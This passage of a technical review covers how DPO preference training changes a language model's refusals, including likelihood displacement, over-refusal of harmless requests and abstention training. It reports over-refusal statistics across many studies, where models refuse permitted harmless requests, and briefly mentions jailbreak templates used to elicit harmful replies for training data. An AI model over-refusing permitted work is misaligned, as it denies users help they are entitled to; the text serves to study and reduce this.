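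Their remedy, called distillation, first trains a reward model on the preferences, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. Because this target is finite, training doesn't keep widening the gap. Distillation performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and much better when they were biased. The reward model can also score unlabelled pairs, including pairs with refusals. Including refusals matters because distilling only the correct and wrong answers would fix the odds between them but leave the probability of refusal undetermined.

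### How rejected responses come to dominate

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three things that tend to happen as DPO training proceeds:

- The probability of the rejected response drops much faster than that of the chosen response changes.
- Training turns into suppression of rejected responses and loses its ability to steer the chosen ones.
- Probability disperses to responses that were in no pair.

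They trace all three to the ratio π(chosen)/π(rejected). The loss is that many times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen response's. In the example above, the ratio is 0.6 at the start, 7 at P and 10 at Q. As the model separates the pair better, the loss depends more on pushing the rejected response down.

To watch this happen, Yan and colleagues trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first but later lost it along with the rejected ones, while the two responses that appeared in no pair gained it. The researchers acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the effect, because it was trained on the same data up to 2,000 times, while developers typically train a real model on each pair once.

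Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also blame the rejected response. A log-probability can't rise above 0, but it can fall without limit. In the example, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.3 to 1 adds only 0.12 to the margin, while lowering the wrong answer's probability can add any amount. This argument is weaker for long responses, because their log-probabilities start far below 0 and have more room to rise. Still, when Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell. They made 100 passes over the data, so this run was also far longer than usual.

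The most common repair adds an SFT term, which raises the loss whenever the chosen response is improbable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

With α = 1, the loss is 0.93 for P and 2.86 for Q, so it now favors P. In Cho and colleagues' run, the term raised the probability of the chosen responses too far. It approached 100%, and the model moved a long way from the reference. At common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1), the term pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO part does.

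Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero then soon does little to reduce the loss. If the mixture is equal and the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. This rules out Q, where the correct answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the added SFT term and 74.3 with Bounded-DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be noise.

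Yan and colleagues tried a gentler change, using a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one. This beat plain DPO on mathematics, but in a poem-writing test the benefit disappeared once the rejected response's β fell below about 0.08, with the chosen response's β held at 0.1.

### The squeezing effect

Training against one token can raise another token's probability by far more than the first one loses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. A training step against one token lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability.

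Suppose that at some point in a reply the rejected token has probability 0.01 and three others have 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14. One large step (of size 1, applied to the raw scores) leaves the rejected token with 0.002 and the others with 0.69, 0.20 and 0.10. The most likely token gains 0.09, nearly all of it from the other two, because the rejected token loses less than 0.01. If the rejected token is instead the most likely, with 0.60, and the others have 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, the same step cuts it to 0.45 and all three of the others gain.

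DPO also pushes the chosen token up. While the two responses share the same preceding text, this upward push cancels the squeeze on all other scores, as in the simple model with independent scores. Once the responses diverge, their tokens follow different texts, so the upward push no longer directly offsets the downward push at positions inside the rejected response.

Ren and Sutherland trained several small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both became less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers identified the model's most probable token at each position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the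 log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in three small models for writing code.

The squeeze could make refusals more or less likely, depending on what the model already favoured. If its most likely continuation opens with "I'm not sure", training against a wrong date can make that refusal more likely, even though no pair contained one. If that continuation is a second wrong date, that date becomes more likely. DPO could therefore increase refusals on one question and reduce them on a similar one. Neither team measured refusals, so this is a prediction from the mechanism.

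The second numerical case explains why on-policy pairs should help. When the model often produces the rejected response, lowering that response's probability can free a meaningful amount for other responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model has already learned to avoid.

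*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can also barely teach a chosen response that the reference model gives almost no chance. For example, if training raises the probability of a one-word answer from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² with β = 0.1, the answer's implicit reward rises by 1.84. If the rejected response's probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.14, even though the model will still almost never give the answer.

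Yan and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy pairs on mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, two Baichuan2 models wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from another model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

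| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no DPO) | (no DPO) | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| The model itself | The model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | The model itself | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| The model itself | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Fully on-policy pairs worked best for both models. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the two settings with rejected responses from other sources did worse than no DPO at all, as the squeezing account predicts. The larger model's results fit that account less well, since fully off-policy pairs came second.

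Ren and Sutherland propose a different fix for off-policy data: running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so DPO has more probability to reduce. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one trained in the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The drawback for safety training is that the extra SFT would first teach the model to imitate the harmful replies.

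*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser and keeps the data the same. In its analysis, the push against rejected responses grows fastest in the directions where the loss has the sharpest curvature, and an optimiser that avoids sharp curvature weakens the squeeze.

### When training on refusals weakens them

The clearest evidence that likelihood displacement can change refusals comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judging model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. If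 both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the preference pairs rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops.

The problem arose because the paired replies were similar. Both models already refused most of these requests, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler setting by training models on a single prompt with one-word replies. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability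 went to "Yes".

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its vector, and a token's score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is (−1, −1), and moving the state by that amount changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The subtraction removed most of what makes "No" a negative answer because "Never" shares it, and two refusals share what makes them refusals in much the same way.

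For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), which compares a model's internal states as it processes the chosen and rejected responses. They trained three models on subsets of UltraFeedback with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Earlier researchers had suggested a simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but it did not predict displacement.

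To prevent the drop in refusals, the researchers used the score to filter the refusal data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores after correcting for length. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Filtering worked when they kept up to about 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals lowered refusal rates, just as training on pairs of two refusals did.

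All these pairs were on-policy, which complicates the advice from the mathematics experiments. Rejected responses sampled from the model have enough probability for training to reduce, but a model that responds consistently will often produce two replies that differ mainly in wording. A developer who wants to strengthen refusals needs pairs of responses that the model could plausibly produce but that do clearly different things. Yan and colleagues discarded problems whose solutions were all good or all bad, which may have removed many near-identical pairs.

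Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, keep similar pairs but modify the loss to require a wide margin between responses that differ in meaning and a narrow one between responses that mean nearly the same thing. Training with this loss produced outputs that won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons in the paper's tests of general chat quality.

Displacement doesn't always reduce refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, ran SFT and then DPO on base models from eight families, using the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made the models safer but also more prone to refuse harmless requests. In Gemma-2, the model whose likelihoods they plotted, the chosen responses lost probability as well. Their alternative loss penalises moving either response's probability away from its reference value, and it reduced both problems. However, it also changes how much weight each pair receives, so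 the experiment doesn't prove that displacement caused the extra refusals.

The two studies used different starting models and data. Razin and colleagues began with chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them largely on pairs of refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with models that had received only general instruction training, and used pairs from other sources. A fall in the probability of chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become more conservative, because it doesn't show which responses gained probability.

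### Why a better margin may not change the replies

Developers can easily measure the margin during training, and a rising margin looks like progress. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured something slightly different, ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, two models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, each scored only 42%. Correcting for length raised the figures to 54% and 53%. Without that correction, perfect training on people's true preferences would have given a median of about 99% across a range of β values.

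A model can improve its margin on every pair and still rank many of them wrongly, because the margin measures change since the start of training. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one. If training shifts the odds toward the chosen response by a factor of about 12, as it did for policy P, the loss for this pair is also 0.578, but the rejected response is still 86 times as probable. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom corrected the reference model's wrong rankings.

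Even a correct ranking may have little effect on what the model writes. The chosen responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiment had an average log-probability of about −90 after SFT, or roughly 1 in 10³⁹, so no user will ever see one of them word for word. Training on such a pair changes the model's replies only by shifting the probabilities of other texts, which depend on the same parameters. The margin does not measure these shifts. Policy Q, an extreme case, ranks the correct answer above the wrong one by 10 to 1 but nearly always refuses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) likewise objects to scoring models on fixed pairs, because the model may hardly ever produce the responses in them.

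Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's own replies to another model's. The two rose together early in training, while the model was still close to the reference model, but went in opposite directions once it had moved further away. A developer who stops training when ranking accuracy peaks could therefore miss the point at which the replies are best, and would still have to sample replies and count the refusals to learn anything about refusal.

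The same caution applies to the proposed fixes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term largely prevented the probability of chosen responses from falling, but the study did not include a run without the term to confirm that it would otherwise have fallen. The paper also cites Li (2026), who compared 20 DPO variants and found that none reliably outperformed the original after correcting for the number of tests.

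## How preference pairs shape refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Recent open models differ widely in how often they do this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models in 44 languages on prompts made by replacing the harmful words in harmful requests with innocent ones. Under greedy decoding, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct refused 6.1% of these harmless prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 45.1%. Olmo also gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the translated harmful requests, compared with 0.5% for GPT-OSS. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

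### Building the pairs

In the usual safety pair for a harmful request, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful reply. For a harmless request, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal.

Harmful replies can be hard to get from models that already refuse well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its open model of that name, describes two ways to get them. NVIDIA either wrapped harmful requests in templates known to defeat safety training, or asked models directly and kept the replies that a safety classifier flagged. Five open models wrote the responses, and filters removed those that did not match their labels. NVIDIA used the resulting preference pairs to train a reward model, but DPO uses pairs of the same form.

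The chosen refusals can come from people or from the model itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals that its own SFT model generated under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, and adopted the model's refusals. This choice fits the evidence that on-policy responses work better for DPO.

For harmless requests, developers have to decide which kind of response to mark as rejected in each preference pair. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tried two versions, one that paired a better helpful answer with a worse one and another that paired a helpful answer with a refusal. Only the second version contains direct evidence that refusing can be a mistake. Neuwinger and colleagues' method can make that evidence clearer by matching each harmful request with a harmless one that has nearly the same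 wording.

### What a lopsided mixture teaches

A simple model shows why the balance matters. Suppose each request has two possible replies, a refusal and an answer. Let the log-odds of refusing be *a* for a harmless request and *a* + *b* for a harmful one. Then *a* is the general tendency to refuse, and *b* is the extra tendency when a request is harmful. Both start at their values in the SFT model.

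With only two replies, the DPO margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the chosen reply. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so a harmful pair pushes both *a* and *b* up by 0.5, and a harmless pair pushes *a* down by 0.5. The table shows the average push in the first step, leaving out β and the learning rate.

| Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Push on *a* | Push on *b* | Log-odds of refusing harmless requests | Log-odds of refusing harmful requests |
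|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

If all the pairs are harmful, refusals of harmless requests rise half as fast as refusals of harmful ones, and nothing in the data reverses the rise. If 10% are harmless, the early rise is almost as steep, but the model then starts to rank the harmless pairs wrongly, which increases their weight in the gradient and pulls *a* back down. A developer who stops training early may therefore end up with the model at its most conservative. In the last row, the model at first becomes more willing to help with harmful requests too.

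SFT experiments show the same dependence on the mixture. When Zbib and colleagues trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone, three refused over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) kept the refusal examples for a small Brazilian Portuguese model fixed and varied the share of general-purpose examples. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. At 60% it rose to 11.8%, but the test had only 34 prompts, so the increase was only two refusals.

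### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

One 2026 paper attributes over-refusal to the wording of the training requests, and another attributes it to how the model learns from them.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a harmful request consists mostly of harmless material. It may open with "can you help me" or mention making a video, and training links these harmless parts to refusal along with the harmful part. To test this idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request, keep everything else, and confirm that it would answer the result.

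They then gave these cleaned requests to a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to rarely refuse. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. Rewriting the cleaned requests to share much less with the originals reduced this to 45.4%, as the wording account predicts.

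If the wording causes these refusals, harmless training examples with matching wording should reduce them more than generic ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, and the one trained with matched examples refused 1.0%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rates were 99.9% and 59.2%, respectively. But with the matched examples, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, so evasive or garbled replies counted as answers.

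In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) look at the gradient that each training prompt produces. If two prompts have similar gradients, learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 that merely looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones during safety SFT. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed high. They conclude that this similarity comes from pretraining and that ordinary SFT does not reduce it.

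One proposed remedy for refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful is an extra stage before safety training, which pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmful-looking prompts. With this stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts under greedy decoding, up from 34%. It answered only 53% when the harmful-looking prompts used in the extra stage were instead added, with answers, to the supervised fine-tuning data. The extra stage barely changed the share of safe replies to harmful prompts, which was 94% with it and 95% without it. It seems to make replies slightly worse, since a judging model preferred replies from the model trained with the stage in 45.8% of comparisons with the model trained without it.

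The explanations are compatible. Shared wording is one reason two prompts might have similar gradients, and in the small model above, the shared term *a* carries a refusal from harmful requests to harmless ones. But the explanations differ on where a developer should intervene. Xue and colleagues would add better-matched harmless examples, while Lu and colleagues' comparison suggests that such examples work only partly if the model still represents harmful and harmless prompts alike.

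Neither team tested DPO. A DPO update also uses the gradient at a particular prompt, so refusals should spread to similar prompts in the same way. Training on harmless pairs would also make the model more willing to answer similar harmful requests. Likelihood displacement could also add or remove refusals.

### Studies in which DPO reduced over-refusal

Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*, give the clearest demonstration that DPO can remove unwanted refusals. They first ran SFT on Phi-3, a 7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and found that over-refusal depended heavily on which model wrote the safety examples. Phi-3 refused 94.4% of 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts after training on 2,000 safety responses from GPT-3.5, but 45.2% after training on 20,000 from the newer GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's more detailed and context-aware responses made the difference.

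For DPO, they searched a large pool of harmless prompts and found 2,013 that this second model refused. For each, they used the model's refusal as the rejected response and the most helpful of eight GPT-4o answers as the chosen one. They added 166 harmful prompts, each with a safe response chosen over an unsafe one. After training on these 2,179 pairs, the model refused 15.0% of the OR-Bench prompts, while its share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 98.5% to 97.9%.

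Before training on any safety examples, a comparable Phi-3 model refused 15.7% of the harmless prompts and replied safely to 92.2% of the harmful ones. DPO therefore removed about as much over-refusal as the safety SFT had added, while keeping most of the gain in safety. Most of the improvement was on held-out prompts from the same source as the training pairs. On XSTest, a separate set of 250 hand-written harmless prompts, refusals fell only from 7.2% to 6.0%, a difference of three prompts.

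The Hausa results look just as good at first. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. SFT on 3,000 "gold" examples, machine-translated and then corrected by people, raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 9.6% to 40.5%. DPO then reduced it to 11.0%. With 7,000 uncorrected translations added, the rate was 24.5% after SFT and again 11.0% after DPO.

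Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. However, they drew their pairs from categories of harm, so the data contained no lessons in answering harmless requests. The DPO models also resemble the model from before SFT in almost every respect:

| | Untuned model | After SFT (gold) | After DPO (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 9.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
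| Helpfulness on harmless prompts (0 to 1) | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.023 |

In the published sample replies, the DPO models often repeat the untuned model's text almost word for word, including a Chinese answer to a harmless question. All the models scored 100% for refusing harmful requests, but only because the judge counted incoherent replies as safe. The DPO stage probably undid most of what the models had learned from SFT, including the over-refusal. Over-refusal did fall compared with SFT, but this is poor evidence that DPO improves a model's judgement.

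### Studies in which DPO raised it

Ju and Shimada (2026) got the opposite result in *DPO-AHR*. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 2,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue task. Before DPO, the model refused 3 of 100 harmless prompts that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. Afterwards it refused 31. Unsafe replies to 100 harmful prompts fell from 4 to 1. When they added a phrase meant to get around refusals, unsafe replies fell from 21 to 1.

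The training settings were harsh, with a learning rate ten times that of Rafailov and colleagues and one pair per step instead of 64. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.5 to 26.2, so general damage to the model may partly explain the refusals. Ju and Shimada then added a penalty for changing the parts of the network most involved in refusing. With it, the model refused 15 harmless prompts, and perplexity rose to only 20.2.

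Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments also support this. DPO made their models safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that all the safety-trained models it compares have high over-refusal rates on the hard OR-Bench prompts. Training with its modified version of DPO led to more refusals of these prompts than training with plain DPO, so the choice of loss matters as well as the data.

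Zbib and colleagues observed both directions in one study. After SFT, they applied the same DPO recipe to several models, using 10,000 harmful pairs and 10,000 harmless pairs in which the preferred response was an answer and the rejected one was a refusal. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts and used another model to label the refusals. Each cell shows the refusal rate after SFT, then after DPO.

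| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

DPO did not clearly improve the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in any of the four. In Qwen2.5-7B, the odds of a refusal fell by about 30% for both kinds of prompt, as if training had lowered *a* and left *b* unchanged. Llama became more likely to refuse both kinds. ALLaM refused fewer harmful prompts, with almost no benefit in return. Phi-3 in Karaman and colleagues' study did much better, perhaps because its preference pairs targeted refusals the model itself had got wrong.

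Llama's results also varied widely between runs. When the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, one run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and another refused 74.8%. The two runs used differently ordered training files, but the software reshuffled the data, so the order may not have caused the difference. The 29.5% run refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the run whose pairs explicitly penalised refusals.

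### When the loss improves and the refusals do not

DPO can also fail to change refusals at all. Menezes and colleagues report three failed attempts to make their Manacá models stop complying with harmful requests, two on an earlier generation and one on the current one. The first used pairs from an existing dataset, the second on-policy pairs, and the third about 28,400 pairs from another public collection.

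In the second attempt, the training measures looked nearly perfect, with an average margin of 1.03 and an implicit reward that ranked almost every training pair correctly. The model still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of the chosen refusal against the harmful reply by about 30,000, but the refusal can remain unlikely if it was rare enough before training. Menezes and colleagues similarly argue that a strong tendency to comply can persist when the dataset is small.

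SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples, taught the model to refuse harmful requests after DPO had failed to do so. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers did not report over-refusal for the DPO versions, so the study shows only that these pairs were too weak to teach refusal to a model that hardly ever refused.

### When the pairs teach the wrong lesson

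General preference datasets often contain safety pairs that nobody designed for that purpose. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the developers built 378,341 preference pairs by sampling responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and a random other response became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that after DPO on this data, the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests depended partly on features of the request unrelated to harm, a weakness almost absent from the SFT model.

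To find the cause, the study measured how the model's internal activations differed between the unwanted replies and the earlier refusals. It then ranked the preference pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched that pattern. In many of the top-ranked pairs, a harmful reply was labeled as better than a refusal. Retraining from the SFT model without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. Because only the pairs changed between runs, these results are stronger evidence than a correlation that the top-ranked pairs contributed to the harmful replies.

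DPO on the original data had also reduced over-refusal, from 14.4% of XSTest prompts after SFT to 6.8%. Swapping the 30,000 labels raised it to 11.2%, and swapping 30,000 labels at random raised it almost as much, to 10.8%. Noisy labels may therefore be enough to produce the increase, even without an added preference for refusals. With standard errors of about two points, some of the increase may also be chance.

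### What sets the direction of change

DPO alone does not determine whether over-refusal rises or falls, since the same loss produced both results. The starting model explains much of the difference between studies. The large reductions came after SFT had left models refusing 40% or more of harmless prompts, while Ju and Shimada's model refused only 3% and had almost no room to improve. In the Hausa study, over-refusal fell even though no pair rewarded answering a harmless request, so it is more plausible that SFT caused the over-refusal than that the pairs reduced it.

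The starting rate can't be the whole explanation. In the Arabic study, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B refused nearly the same share of prompts after SFT, about 22% of harmless ones and 92.8% of harmful ones. Training on the same preference pairs then moved their refusal rates in opposite directions, possibly because the responses in the pairs were more probable under one model than the other. That would change how training redistributed probability among responses, but Zbib and colleagues did not test this explanation.

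The preference pairs are the part of training a developer can most directly control. Xiao and Aranguri's retraining shows that changing them alters which requests a model refuses, and Karaman and colleagues' results suggest that a few thousand well-chosen pairs can correct over-refusal with little loss of safety. However, Karaman and colleagues did not run DPO from the same starting point with different pairs, so their study can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the model's own mistakes.

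Separating these causes would require training several starting models on several sets of pairs, with repeated runs of each combination. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes part of such a design. It trains Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the same pairs with different labels, repeats each condition with five random seeds, and counts refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately.

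## Training a model to say that it does not know

"I don't know" is a good reply only from a model that lacks the answer, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it. Developers who want to teach a model to say "I don't know" therefore have to find out what that particular model knows before they build its preference pairs. They also have to decide how reliably the model must answer a question correctly to count as knowing the answer, and this threshold strongly affects how often the trained model refuses.

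### Building pairs from the model's own answers

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, ran an early experiment of this kind on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from 2023. They asked it each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times at temperature 1.0 and checked each reply for the reference answer. A question counted as known only if all ten replies contained it. The model met this standard on 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions.

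SFT trained the model to reply to known questions with one of its own correct answers and to unknown questions with a fixed statement that the question was beyond its knowledge. For DPO, the team first ran SFT on half of the training questions and then sampled replies to the other half from the resulting model. In the preference pairs, for known questions the team marked a correct answer as preferred over the fixed refusal, and for unknown questions it marked the refusal as preferred over a wrong answer the model had given. Training used a β of 0.1 and one pass through the pairs.

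The team also added a small SFT term to the loss. Without it, the share of replies that were correct answers or correct refusals fell from 77.89% to 66.14%, because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the evaluation, which searched for the fixed wording and would have counted a rephrased refusal as a wrong answer.

The table gives results under greedy decoding, as percentages of all questions. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, was not used in training. The "prompt only" row shows results for the original model when instructed to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know.

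| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: rightly declined | TriviaQA: total | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: rightly declined | Natural Questions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |

SFT made the model very conservative. It wrongly declined 19.24% of the TriviaQA questions, which is 43% of those it had answered correctly ten times out of ten, and it answered another 6.00% wrongly. DPO produced many more correct answers and fewer correct refusals. The other 22.11% of its replies were wrong refusals or wrong answers. If the two models were about equally accurate when they answered "unknown" questions, wrong refusals and wrong answers would each be roughly 11% of the DPO model's replies. It would then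 have a little over half as many wrong refusals as the SFT model and nearly twice as many wrong answers.

DPO made the model less conservative than SFT did, but still far more conservative than the original Llama-2-7b-chat, which hardly ever said that it did not know unless prompted to.

One likely reason for the difference is that SFT never shows the model that a refusal can be a mistake, while the pairs for known questions do. The way the team built the pairs may also have favoured answering. Each pair for an unknown question needed a wrong answer as the rejected response, so the team could not build a pair from a question that the SFT model declined in every sample.

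However, some of DPO's apparent benefit may come from having had less SFT. The SFT model in the table learned from the whole dataset, while the DPO model had SFT on only half of it, and the team reported no results for that half-trained model before DPO. Two other methods that used the same preferences, including PPO, also answered more TriviaQA questions correctly than SFT (35.90% and 38.37%), but they too started from SFT on half the data.

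Greedy decoding also gives only one reply per question, so these results don't show whether repeated samples would agree. The team released its trained models in a public repository, *Say I Dont Know*, so anyone could test this.

### How the threshold sets the amount of refusal

Requiring ten correct replies out of ten is stricter than it may sound. The table shows how likely a question is to be labeled "known" under this rule and under one that requires only five.

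| Accuracy on a single sample | Known if all ten are correct | Known if at least five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 30% | nearly 0% | 15% |

Under the strict rule, a question the model answers correctly nine times in ten has a 65% chance of being labelled unknown. If it is, DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal over one of its rare mistakes. Some of the "right refusals" in the results are therefore over-refusals in the ordinary sense, because the model would probably have answered correctly.

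Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that Llama-2-7b-chat answered 54.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly with greedy decoding before any abstention training, nine percentage points more than the share that Cheng and colleagues counted as known. Roughly one in six of the questions that the model would have got right may therefore be labelled "unknown", although the two teams' procedures differed in some details.

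A threshold amounts to a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

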